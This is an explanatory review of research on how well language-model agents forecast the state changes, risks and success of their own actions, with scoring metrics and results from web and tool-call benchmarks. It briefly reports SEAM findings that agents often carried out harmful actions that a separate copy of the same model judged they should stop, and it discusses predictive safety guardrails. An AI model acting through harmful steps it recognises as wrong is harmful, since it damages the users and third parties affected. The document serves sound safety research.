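# How accurately language models predict the outcomes of their own actions

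## What is predicted, and how predictions are scored

A language model is a program that continues text, and an agent is a language model that repeatedly reads an observation, chooses an action, and reads the result. The actions may be clicks in a browser or tool calls, which are structured requests to run a program, such as sending an email or changing a database record. Before an action runs, the operator can ask the model what the action will do, whether it will cause harm, and whether the whole task will succeed. Each answer is a forecast that can be checked against what happens. Researchers have tested such forecasts on websites, business tools, simulated households and programming tasks. Their accuracy figures differ widely, in part because the studies ask different questions, test different models and use different scoring rules.

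### The agent loop

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the loop between agent and environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. At step t the environment has a state s_t, which is everything in it that an action can change. The agent sees only an observation o_t, usually a small part of the state. It has a task g and a history h_t = (o_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), and it uses a rule called its policy, π(a_t | h_t, g), to pick an action a_t. The environment then moves to a new state according to p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) and returns a new observation. A trajectory is one attempt at a task, from the first observation to the last.

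The policy chooses the next action, and the environment's rule determines the result. A world model imitates that rule. Zhu notes that the same language model can serve as a policy or a world model, depending on what text it receives and what it has to continue.

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an agent to clear Thursday afternoon. The agent has listed the calendar, found a project review at 15:00, and drafted a tool call that would delete the entry by its identifier, but has not yet run it. The state includes the entry, the weekly series it belongs to, the copies in six colleagues' calendars, and the meeting room booking. The agent has seen only one line of text with a title and a time.

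### Three questions about one deletion

A state prediction is a prediction of what the environment will return after an action and what it will then contain. For example, a model deleting a 15:00 meeting might predict that the tool will reply "deleted" and that the entry will be gone. The reply may not reflect every change to the contents, since a tool may return a bare confirmation and also delete every later meeting in the series. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the two separately. The tested model receives the stored data, the tool call and the tool's program code, and outputs a predicted reply and a list of changes to the data. "Feedback Match" requires the predicted reply to equal the real one exactly. "Config Match" applies the listed changes to the data and requires the result to equal the data that the real tool left behind.

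Exact matching is a harsh rule for text. In that benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched only 15% of the replies to failed calls because it returned the error message without the structure around it, although it was right about the data every time. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) uses a looser rule, in which a judge compares the agent's prediction, written in its own words, with the true next observation. The judge marks the prediction wrong if it gets the action's effect wrong, for instance by predicting success when the action failed. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses multiple choice, showing models two candidate next pages and asking which one would follow. Percentages from different formats can't be compared directly, because 55% is close to guessing on a choice between two pages but could be respectable for exact matches.

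A risk forecast predicts whether an action will cause harm or break a rule. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the forecaster receives the context, the candidate action and a set of safety rules. It returns a label (risky or not), the rules it expects the action to violate, and a reason in text. A model can predict the resulting state correctly and still misjudge the risk. For example, it may predict that deleting a meeting will send cancellation notices to six colleagues, but not count it as harm that the user had no authority to cancel the meeting.

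The remaining kind of prediction is a success forecast, the probability that the agent will complete the whole task. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, writes its target as P(Y = 1 | h_t), where Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. He predicts the eventual outcome rather than the correctness of the current step because a long task has many valid paths, which makes "the correct step" ill-defined. In the calendar case, the deletion may succeed and the task may still fail because a 16:30 call is in a second calendar that the agent never opened. Conversely, a checker that tests only whether the afternoon is empty will record a success after a harmful deletion.

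People want these answers before the agent acts because some actions can't be undone. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) sorts actions on this basis. A read, such as a search, leaves the state unchanged, so a mistaken read does little harm. An error in a state-changing action is permanent, because editing the agent's history doesn't restore a changed record. Chae and colleagues use the example of a web agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable flight ticket. An agent or supervisor that could foresee the loss would stop, check, or ask the user first.

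### Who predicts

Sometimes the acting model makes the forecast itself, in the same response as the action. Hathidara's agent writes its action on one line and, on the next, a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the attempt will succeed. If the number is missing or unreadable, the scoring program fills in 50. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model produced a readable number in only 8% of samples, so most of its forecasts were recorded as 50 and couldn't be used to rank those attempts by likelihood of success.

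In other studies, a second copy of the acting model makes the prediction. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model for the agent that repairs software and the agent that estimates whether the repair will pass the tests. The estimating agent has its own instructions and may read files but not run code. It makes its estimate before the work starts, or at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, or after the repair is complete, so the information available to it varies while the model stays the same.

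A model acting as an agent may go ahead with a task even when a second copy of it recognises that it should stop. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screens. When asked separately, models that reasoned before answering judged that they should stop on 90–97% of harmful tasks. The same models often confirmed the harmful action when acting as agents.

The predictor can also be a different model from the agent. *ObsSpec* (2026) pairs an 8-billion-parameter agent with a 0.6-billion-parameter predictor that guesses a tool's output while the tool is still running, and 66.4% of 47,762 guesses matched exactly. The aim is speed, and the figure doesn't measure how well the agent itself could have predicted the output. Zhao and colleagues use the same model to act and predict by default, then swap in other predictors to see whether the pairing matters.

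Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, point out that when asked to predict its success on a short programming task, a model that produces long hidden reasoning before it answers can solve the task in that reasoning and report the result instead of predicting it. On single-step tasks, they set the reasoning allowance to zero to rule this out.

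### Whose action

Most studies of state prediction test models on actions they did not choose. Chae and colleagues had people carry out 100 instructions from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and asked four models to predict the result of each action. *EnvSimBench* tests seven newer, larger models on tool calls from recorded runs of a GPT-4o-mini agent. Zhao and colleagues also test their risk forecasters on recorded trajectories.

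Recordings of someone else's actions are practical for testing because every model gets the same questions and the correct answers are already known. But they are only indirect evidence of how well a model predicts the outcomes of its own actions, and it is hard to tell whether they overstate or understate that ability. A model may find its own actions easier to predict because they are the kind it tends to choose. They may also be harder, because the same misunderstanding can cause both a wrong action and a wrong prediction. For example, an agent that mistakes a weekly series for a single meeting will delete the entry and predict that only one meeting disappears. A test that uses someone else's sensible actions does not include such errors.

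A success forecast is by definition a prediction about the model making it. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) showed models only the descriptions of tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and asked for the probability that they would solve each one. On one task, both GLM-5.2, a large model, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small one, gave 88%. GLM-5.2 then solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The forecast was about right for GLM-5.2 and wrong for Qwen3.5-9B, so the task alone doesn't determine whether a forecast is correct.

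Some cases fall in between. The part of Hathidara's work that uses recorded data compares the trained model's confidence with outcomes that the untrained version produced, so the model is predicting the results of an earlier version's actions.

### Forecasts past the next step

Predicting what a single action does requires knowledge of the environment only. A forecast with a longer horizon, meaning one that reaches several actions ahead, also requires a prediction of what the agent will choose in between. For two steps,

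P(o_{t+2} | h_t, a_t) = Σ P(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t) · π(a_{t+1} | h_{t+1}, g) · P(o_{t+2} | h_{t+1}, a_{t+1}),

where the sum runs over every possible next observation and next action. The middle factor is the agent's own policy. Whether Thursday's room booking survives depends on the calendar software and also on whether the agent, having deleted the meeting, goes on to tidy up the rooms.

Researchers handle the middle factor in different ways. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) fixes it by assumption, with a planner that simulates the candidate action at the first step and no action afterwards. This suits a single intervention in a system that otherwise runs by itself, but is a poor fit for an agent that will soon act again. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) has the agent write out its future as an alternating sequence of proposed actions and expected observations, using each imagined observation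 to choose the next action. A chain in which each predicted state is the input to the next prediction is called a rollout, and small errors can compound along it.

Zhao and colleagues compare a direct forecast, which judges risk at the requested horizon without predicting the steps in between, with an iterative forecast, which predicts those steps first. At horizon 1, the target is the candidate action itself. At horizon 3, it is only the action two places later in the recording, so harm at the second action does not count. The labels come from what the recorded agent did next, so a forecaster that correctly predicts where its own choices would lead can still lose points because the recorded agent chose differently. Success forecasts depend on all of the recorded agent's remaining choices in the task.

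### Scoring yes-or-no forecasts

For risk labels there are four possible results: a warning before a risky action (a true positive, TP), a warning before a safe one (false positive, FP), silence before a risky action (false negative, FN), and silence before a safe one (true negative, TN). With N actions in all,

accuracy = (TP + TN) / N

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP).

Recall is the share of risky actions that draw a warning, and precision is the share of warnings that are correct. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed actions are risky. A program that never warns has an accuracy of 90% and a recall of zero. Another program warns ten times and is right five times. It misses five risky actions and raises five false alarms, so its accuracy is also 90%, but its recall and precision are both 50%. Zhao and colleagues also observed in their recordings that when most actions are safe,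 a model can keep a fairly high accuracy while missing a large part of the risks.

Some scores depend on the base rate, which is how often the event happens in the test set. Precision, for example, falls as risky actions become rarer, even if the forecaster stays the same. Some studies avoid this problem by reporting recall next to the false-alarm rate, FP / (FP + TN), which is calculated from safe actions alone. *SEAM* pairs each harmful task with a harmless twin, and the models that judged "stop" on 90–97% of the harmful tasks also did so on 9–15% of the twins. The results on the twins show that these models were not simply objecting to every task.

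A forecaster can also correctly flag an action as risky but give the wrong reason. Zhao and colleagues add a measure for this, called risk consistency. It is the share of actions marked as risky by either the forecaster or the reference for which the two list at least one violated rule in common. Suppose a forecaster flags the calendar deletion as a leak of private data, when the broken rule was about cancelling other people's meetings. That warning raises its recall but lowers its risk consistency.

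### Scoring probabilities

Let f_i be the forecast for task i, between 0 and 1, and y_i the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The plainest measure is overconfidence, the mean forecast minus the actual success rate:

overconfidence = (1/N) Σ f_i − (1/N) Σ y_i.

Barkan and colleagues, Kaddour and colleagues, and Suvarna and colleagues all report an overconfidence score. The score is an average, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If half the tasks succeed, a forecaster that predicts a 0% chance of success for every task that succeeds and 100% for every task that fails has an overconfidence of zero.

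Calibration is a stricter demand. It requires that, of the tasks with a forecast of 70%, about 70% succeed, and likewise at every other level: P(y = 1 | f = p) = p. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the forecasts into groups of similar value, takes the gap between mean forecast and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps by group size:

ECE = Σ_k (n_k / N) · |mean forecast in group k − success rate in group k|.

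Hathidara uses ten groups of equal width, from 0–10% up to 90–100%. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, warn that the number and type of groups can change which method scores best. They also stress that calibration applies only to the event for which it was measured. In their example, an agent takes two steps that both succeed if the same fair coin lands heads. A forecast of 50% for each step is perfectly calibrated, but multiplying the two gives 25% for the task, which actually succeeds half the time. If the second step needs tails instead, the step forecasts are still perfectly calibrated and their product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds.

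Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures, whatever the level of the numbers. Its measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which has a simple meaning. Draw one success and one failure at random; the AUROC is the chance that the success had the higher forecast, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(f_i > f_j | y_i = 1, y_j = 0) + ½ P(f_i = f_j | y_i = 1, y_j = 0).

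An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Small test sets make the estimate imprecise. With 100 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex's predictions before execution, with a 95% interval from 0.50 (no skill) to 0.75 (a fair amount).

When an agent gives a forecast at every step, a pooled AUROC compares steps from all tasks and all points in time. Hathidara shows that this figure mixes several effects. Confidence may be higher on successful attempts because the tasks are easy, the attempt is going well, or the attempt is near its end. He separates these effects by comparing attempts at the same task, and then only at the same step number. As a control, he adds a "forecaster" that uses only the step count and gives later steps lower scores. Over all steps, it can match or beat a real confidence signal, as expected where failed attempts run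 longer than successful ones.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (f_i − y_i)².

The Brier score is (f − y)², where f is the forecast probability of success and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It is useful for training as well as for marking because honest forecasts get the best expected score. If the true chance of success is p, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is lowest at f = p. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper. The absolute difference |f − y| is not strictly proper. With p = 0.3, its expected value is 0.3 + 0.4f, so a forecaster does best by reporting 0%.

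A Brier score is hard to interpret without the base rate. If a share b of the tasks succeeds, a forecaster that predicts b every time scores b(1 − b). GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks in Kaddour and colleagues' test, so forecasting 35% for every task would have scored 0.23. The model's forecasts scored 0.33 before execution and 0.40 after, both worse. The comparison is a little unfair, since a model does not know its success rate in advance, but it gives a sense of how useful the individual forecasts were.

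### Two forecasters and 100 tasks

The measures can rank the same two forecasters differently, as in an invented example where 30 of 100 tasks succeed. Forecaster A gives every task a 30% chance of success. Forecaster B gives 90% to each task that will succeed and 70% to each that will fail.

| | A | B | B after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast | 30% | 76% | 30% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 46 points | 0 |
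| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.346 | 0 |

A's forecasts form a single group with a mean of 30% and a success rate of 30%, so its ECE is zero. Every pairing of a success with a failure is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.

For B, the mean forecast is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 70% = 76%. The group at 90% always succeeds, a gap of 10 points, and the group at 70% never does, a gap of 70 points, so the ECE is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.52. This is higher than the overconfidence of 0.46 because B's forecasts are slightly too low when it succeeds, and the ECE adds that error while overconfidence subtracts it. With only two groups, below and above 50%, all of B's forecasts would fall into the upper group and the ECE would be 0.46. The Brier score is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.346.

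A scores better than B on ECE, Brier score and overconfidence, but it is useless for choosing which tasks to attempt because it gives every task the same 30% forecast. B's only defect is that its stated probabilities are wrong, and anyone who has seen its record can correct them by reading 90% as 100% and 70% as 0%, which makes every forecast right. Relabelling can't improve A, because replacing 30% with another constant c gives a Brier score of 0.21 + (c − 0.3)², which is lowest at c = 0.3.

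A decomposition of the Brier score that Lin and colleagues trace to Murphy (1973) locates the difference:

Brier = reliability − resolution + b(1 − b).

Reliability is the mean squared gap between each group's forecast and its success rate. Resolution is the mean squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall rate b. Relabelling the forecasts can remove the reliability term but cannot create resolution. The sum is 0 − 0 + 0.21 for A and 0.346 − 0.21 + 0.21 for B.

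The labels still matter to anyone who acts on them without correcting them. Barkan and colleagues offered models contracts that paid one dollar for a solved task and cost one dollar for a failed one. If the chance of success is p, the expected profit is 2p − 1 dollars, so a contract is worth accepting only when p is above 50%. On the 100 tasks here, A would decline every contract and earn nothing, while B would accept every contract and lose 40 dollars. With corrected labels, B would accept 30 contracts and earn 30 dollars.

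This kind of recalibration needs a record of past outcomes and works only while new tasks resemble the old ones. It also adds no information to the forecasts. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from the old numbers to new ones, to GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts about its finished repairs. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when they instructed the model to look for bugs before it gave a number. But a rising curve preserves the order of the forecasts, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. Well-calibrated forecasts that separate successes from failures so weakly must lie mostly close to the overall success rate of 35%, so the recalibrated forecaster is much more like A than B.

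## Predicting how a web page will change

In October 2024, Chae and colleagues reported that leading language models could barely predict what a click would do. Their test asked models to choose between the real next page and the page from the same trajectory whose text most resembled it. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly 54.75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and all four did much worse than people. GPT-4 Turbo scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *New AI web navigation system uses world models to predict outcomes*, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was close to guessing. With 100 questions, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the scores don't reliably rank the models.

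Chae and colleagues tested whether language models could choose which of two candidate pages would result from an action on a website. The test presented the pages as accessibility trees, which are text outlines listing a page's links, buttons and text, each with an identifying number. In the paper's sample question, the action is a click on "Add to Wish List", and both candidates are outlines of a page titled "My Wish List" with the same menus. A model can correctly expect the wish list to open and still not know which outline to choose, so the test doesn't quite support the paper's conclusion that language models have no world model of the web.

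A year later, models scored much higher on the same kind of question. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) took pages from WebArena and OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, and again used the most similar page from the same trajectory as the false candidate. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B chose correctly 77% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 86%. Newer models can't fully explain the improvement, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been near chance in the 2024 test. Page similarity can't either, because the three models still scored 78–84% on the most similar pairs. Other details of the test may matter more. Mei and colleagues left out the first and last steps of each trajectory, and according to their formula, the model also received the reasoning the agent wrote before acting, which could hint at the expected result. The near-chance figure is best read as a result from one test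 of 2024 models.

### Describing only what changes

Chae and colleagues also measured how much an agent would gain from knowing the outcomes. They gave the four models ten possible actions, one chosen by a person and nine generated by GPT-4o-mini. Without the outcomes, the models picked the person's action 49% of the time on average, compared with 10% for random guessing. GPT-4o picked it 53% of the time, and 73% when it also saw the page that each action led to. Because GPT-4o was shown these pages and didn't have to predict them, the 20-point gain is roughly what a perfect predictor could add. Even with the outcomes, GPT-4o disagreed with the person on about a quarter of the questions.

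Chae and colleagues trained a model to predict the outcomes of actions without running them. They had a GPT-4o-mini agent attempt invented tasks on the WebArena sites and recorded about 14,000 examples of a page, an action and the next page. The full outline of a page runs to about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), and a click often changes only a small part of it, so a model trained to write out the next page would mostly learn to copy. They therefore used a program to match elements in the outlines of the two pages by name, role and position, and to list what the action had added, deleted or updated. A language model turned the list into a short description of what had changed, such as a price. The predictor, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, learned to produce this description from the user's instruction, the current page and the action.

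At each step, the finished agent considered three candidate actions and predicted the result of each. A separate scoring model rated the predicted results, and the agent took the highest-rated action. This raised GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena from 12.8% to 16.6%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 9.4% to 13.5%. Chae and colleagues also tested variants of the system on a sample of 200 tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The full system solved 44 tasks. It solved 36 when the scoring model saw the actions but no predictions, and 35 when an untrained GPT-4o-mini made the predictions. With a predictor trained to write out the whole next page, it solved only 29, fewer than with no predictions at all.

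The trained predictor helped even though it missed most of what happened. Chae and colleagues split the true descriptions into sentences and had GPT-4o judge how many of them the predictions covered. The trained model's predictions covered 43%, and GPT-4o's own covered 34%. They also classified 50 of the trained model's faulty predictions. In 42%, the model invented something, such as products that the shop didn't sell. In another 26%, it misjudged how a page element works, for example by predicting correct search results after the agent had typed a new query without deleting the old one. Another 24% were true but too general to be useful, and the rest included predictions that skipped ahead to a later page.

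### WebDreamer

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, started from the opposite assumption, that a language model trained on much of the web already has a usable idea of how websites behave. Their method, WebDreamer, needs no training. It first appeared in November 2024, and the results below come from the paper's 2025 version. At each step t, with the page o_t in view, WebDreamer works as follows:

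1. The agent proposes several candidate actions.
2. A language model removes candidates that are clearly irrelevant to the task, leaving a set A′.
3. For each remaining action a, a language model receives a screenshot and writes a short description of how the page would change. This is the simulation, sim(o_t, a).
4. GPT-4o judges whether the imagined result completes the task (1 point), is on the right track (0.5) or is wrong (0). WebDreamer averages these scores over several simulations of the same action.
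5. The agent executes the action with the highest average, a_t = argmax over a in A′ of score(sim(o_t, a)), reads the real page that results, and starts again.

In the paper's illustration, an agent looking for a disk in an online shop can click "Office Products", click "Electronics", or type "Disk" into the search box. GPT-4o predicts what would follow each action, and clicking "Electronics" scores highest, at 0.8. The scoring instructions warn that the predicted changes may not match the real site, and tell GPT-4o to treat an unreasonable one as a probable failure.

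Gu and colleagues tested the method on VisualWebArena, which has 233 tasks on three simulated sites, and on two sets of tasks on real websites. The table gives success rates in percent for an agent that acts without simulating outcomes first and for WebDreamer with different models as the predictor.

| Predictor | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) |
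|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 17.6 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.2 | 17.2 | 31.0 |
| Dreamer-7B | 24.0 | 21.9 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 18.3 | 21.0 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 25.0 | 23.6 | 37.0 |

With GPT-4o as the predictor, the agent did better on all three benchmarks, although the gain on Mind2Web-Live was only five tasks. The untrained Qwen models helped on Online-Mind2Web but made the agent slightly worse on Mind2Web-Live. On VisualWebArena, a method that tries actions for real and then backtracks scored higher than WebDreamer, at 26.2%, but took four to five times as long. It also depends on resetting the site after a mistake, which isn't possible on a real website once the agent has placed an order.

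Dreamer-7B is Qwen2-VL-7B trained to predict how an action will change a web page. To make its training data, Gu and colleagues ran a program that visited public web pages and clicked, hovered, typed and selected options largely at random. Qwen2-VL-72B then compared the screenshots from before and after each action and described the difference. This produced 3.1 million examples from 1.2 million web addresses, 84% of them clicks. Some of the descriptions may be wrong because a model wrote them, but training on them made a small model nearly as useful as GPT-4o. Further training on 25,000 examples from each of the three VisualWebArena sites raised the success rate there from 21.9% to 23.2%. The gain came from the classifieds and shopping sites, while performance on the Reddit-style forum didn't change. Gu and colleagues suggest that the forum's long pages of text make the effects of an action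 hard to infer.

On Online-Mind2Web, WebDreamer still beat the agent without simulation when it simulated two or three steps ahead, but by less than when it simulated one. Gu and colleagues found that the model tended to generate convenient next actions that weren't available on the predicted page. Every candidate action then seemed to lead towards the goal, so the scores no longer separated good actions from bad ones.

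### Faithful predictions and useful ones

The two 2024 papers seem to conflict, because Chae and colleagues found that GPT-4o could hardly predict the next page, while Gu and colleagues used GPT-4o's predictions to solve more tasks. They measured different things. A faithful prediction matches the page that actually follows. To choose an action, an agent needs only a prediction that puts the candidates in the right order. If ẑ(a) is the predicted result of action a, V is the score given to it, and a* is the best action, the agent chooses correctly whenever

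V(ẑ(a*)) > V(ẑ(a)) for every other candidate a.

This condition doesn't use the real next page. GPT-4o might predict that "Electronics" will show laptops and headphones and that "Office Products" will show paper and pens. If the electronics page really shows cameras and televisions, the prediction is wrong about every product but still sends an agent looking for a disk to the right place. An almost perfectly accurate prediction can also fail to help the agent choose between actions. If two buttons order the same shirt in different sizes, the confirmation pages may differ in one word, and a predictor that misses only that word can't help the agent choose the right button.

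The predictions probably carry useful information, and the gains don't come only from having a second look at several candidate actions. Two small comparisons support this. On the shopping tasks, Gu and colleagues had the scoring model rate the actions directly, with no simulation, which helped a little but much less than WebDreamer did. In Chae and colleagues' sample of 200 tasks, removing the predictions reduced the number of successes from 44 to 36.

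Gu and colleagues also tested the predictors separately from the agent. They took 141 pages from 44 tasks and paired the correct action on each page with wrong actions, 279 in all. Each predictor described the results of the actions, and the usual scoring step rated these descriptions without comparing them with the real pages. The correct action scored at least as high as the wrong one in 87.1% of pairs with GPT-4o as the predictor, 88.5% with Dreamer-7B and 86.4% with the untrained Qwen2-VL-7B.

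A tie counts as correct in these figures, so a predictor that wrote the same vague sentence for every action could score 100% by tying every pair. The test also hardly separates the predictors. On the strictest measure, which requires the correct action to rank first or tie for first on every page of a task, the best and worst predictors differ by two tasks out of 44. Gu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between this measure and success on Mind2Web-Live. This suggests that the measure reflects something relevant to choosing actions, but it does not show how often the predicted page was right.

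This difference matters to someone deciding whether to let an agent act. A ranking only compares the available actions, so if all of them would buy a non-refundable ticket, the top-ranked one will too. A user who wants to know beforehand whether they could get the money back needs the model to predict that correctly, and a higher success rate is weak evidence that it can.

### Training predictions to tell actions apart

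*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (September 2026) trains models to distinguish between the outcomes of different actions. This requires examples of different actions taken on the same page, which an ordinary recording doesn't provide. The researchers merged 2,839 recorded trajectories from the WebArena sites wherever they passed through the same page. This gave 7,730 pages with more than one recorded action, and 30,920 pairs of outcomes.

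During training, the predictor reads the task, the history, the current page and one action, and describes the expected result. The judge, a second language model called Qwen3-32B, reads this description and two real pages, the one that the action led to and one that a different action led to, and picks the page that the description fits. The predictor earns a reward when the judge picks correctly, plus a smaller one for following the required format. The judge isn't shown the current page or the action, so it can't work out the answer without the description. The predictor can write anything that identifies the right page, and doesn't have to reproduce the page's text.

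The same task is used to test models on pages held out from training, where guessing would score 50%. One of the models compared is the 8-billion-parameter version of *WebWorld* (2026), a web simulator trained on more than a million interactions with the open web. It writes out the next page as an outline.

| Predictor | Descriptions matched to the right page |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% |
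| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to write out the next page | 47.8% |
| WebWorld-8B | 70.2% |
| Dreamer-7B | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained by matching | 80.8% |

Training Qwen3-8B on the recorded pages lowered its score by 15 points when the target was the page's text, and raised it by 18 when the target was a description that the judge could match. In one of the paper's examples, the action opens a menu for choosing a forum on a page for writing a new post. The model trained by matching predicted that the menu would expand and list the available forums. Dreamer-7B predicted that the post would be submitted, which is the result of a different action, and WebWorld-8B produced a long outline that mostly repeated the existing page.

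The new model's lead over Dreamer-7B is less certain. The new model was trained on the websites used in the test, whereas Dreamer-7B was trained on the open web. The new model was also trained against the judge that scored the main test. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, its lead shrank from six points to three.

GPT-4o's score is surprising, given that its predictions had improved WebDreamer's choices. But here GPT-4o worked from a text outline instead of a screenshot, and the judge was given no information about the situation. A prediction that the page will show relevant results may be enough for a scoring model that is also given the current page, but it gives this judge little to match. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did better with the same information, so the score probably depends on how a model words its predictions as well as on what it can predict.

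Better matching also led to better choices of action. On WebPRMBench, where a ranking model has to pick the preferred action over four rejected ones, a trained Qwen2.5-7B was right 55.8% of the time without predictions, 67.6% with predictions from WebWorld-8B, and 72.7% with predictions from the model trained by matching. WebArbiter-7B, a ranking model trained to reason about the choice, reached 74.6% without predicting the next page.

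On WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, a GPT-4o agent that chose a single action at each step completed 13.9% of the tasks. When GPT-4o proposed five actions and picked one, the agent completed 21.8%, and when it also saw the predicted result of each action, it completed 28.5%. Slightly more than half of the gain came from comparing alternatives and the rest from predicting their results. The experiment used only GPT-4o, and a more recent agent that already chooses well might gain less.

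### Current models

Apart from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, all the predictors in that comparison are open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. *WebWorld*, from February, comes closest to a 2026 test of leading commercial models. On its benchmark, which rates simulated pages on nine dimensions, the WebWorld simulator performed about as well as Gemini 3 Pro. It also did better than GPT-5 at supplying predictions to an agent searching for its next action. Both results compare predictors with each other and don't measure how often a model correctly predicts the result of a click. The same Qwen project has since moved on to simulators for agents in general with *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026).

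As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have tested how well the newest frontier models predict the next web page, either by having them choose between candidates or by checking their descriptions against the real result. The 77–86% scores from Mei and colleagues are from models that are now well out of date, so current models may do considerably better.

Such a test would also need neutral instructions. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (October 2026) contains a prompt for predicting the next page on WebArena. The prompt instructs the model to predict bad outcomes truthfully, but also to predict a productive page whenever the action plausibly advances the task. A model that follows the second instruction will tend to miss actions that look sensible but fail, which are the ones an agent needs to be warned about.

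## Predicting what a tool call returns and changes

A web agent usually sees the page that its click produces, but an agent that calls tools may see only a short confirmation. A model can predict that reply correctly and still be wrong about how the call changes the stored data. In an extreme case from Liu and colleagues' EnvSimBench tests of May 2026, the model GLM-5 predicted the exact reply 90% of the time and the resulting data 2% of the time on calls that changed five fields.

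### Right replies and wrong data

EnvSimBench consists of 400 calls in 167 small simulated systems, such as a fund manager's records and a service that checks one-time passwords. The tested model received the stored data and the tool's code and had to predict what each call would do. Liu and colleagues ran the code to get the correct answers, so no judge had to interpret them.

Each table cell gives the percentage of exactly right replies, followed by the percentage of predictions that got the data right. The models answered with their reasoning modes switched off.

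| Model | No change (100 calls) | 1–2 changes (50) | 3–6 changes (200) | 7–12 changes (50) | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84 / 100 | 80 / 22 | 76.5 / 8.5 | 26 / 4 | 72.5 / 32.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 83 / 100 | 84 / 46 | 65 / 17 | 42 / 24 | 69 / 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71 / 100 | 80 / 40 | 75 / 17.5 | 74 / 26 | 74.5 / 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78 / 100 | 96 / 48 | 68 / 17.5 | 68 / 18 | 74 / 42 |
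| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 / 99 | 10 / 40 | 12.5 / 12 | 12 / 16 | 25.5 / 37.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 68 / 99 | 32 / 50 | 22 / 16 | 8 / 22 | 33 / 41.8 |
| GLM-5 | 77 / 100 | 94 / 44 | 81.5 / 14 | 70 / 28 | 80.5 / 41 |

When a call changed nothing, every model predicted the data correctly at least 99% of the time, but a program that always predicted "no change" would score 100% on those calls. That program would score 25% on the whole benchmark, not far below DeepSeek-V3.2's 32.5%. Among calls that changed data, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell from 22% to 8.5% to 4% across groups with increasingly many changed fields. The other models did better, but none exceeded 50% in any of these groups.

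Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 have low reply scores largely because of formatting, so the data scores are the fairer comparison. The other models often predicted the reply correctly but the data incorrectly. When GPT-5.4 got the data wrong, its predicted reply was still exactly right 60–73% of the time, depending on the number of changes (one to six). An agent that checked its understanding by comparing the expected reply with the actual one would find a match in these cases and continue with a wrong belief about the data.

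Liu and colleagues call the fall in accuracy a "state-change cliff". The scoring rule accounts for part of it, because one wrong field makes the whole prediction wrong. If a model gets each field right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets all k fields right with probability q^k. On a larger set with 100 calls at each number of changes, GPT-5.4 was right on 65% of calls with one change. For two, three, four and five changes, the formula then gives 42%, 27%, 18% and 12%, and the actual figures were slightly lower, at 37%, 23%, 13% and 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell much faster than the formula predicts. It went from 81% with one change to 39% with two and 5% with five, where the formula gives 66% and 35%. For some models, then, calls with several changes seem to be harder even apart from the scoring rule.

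### What the models miss

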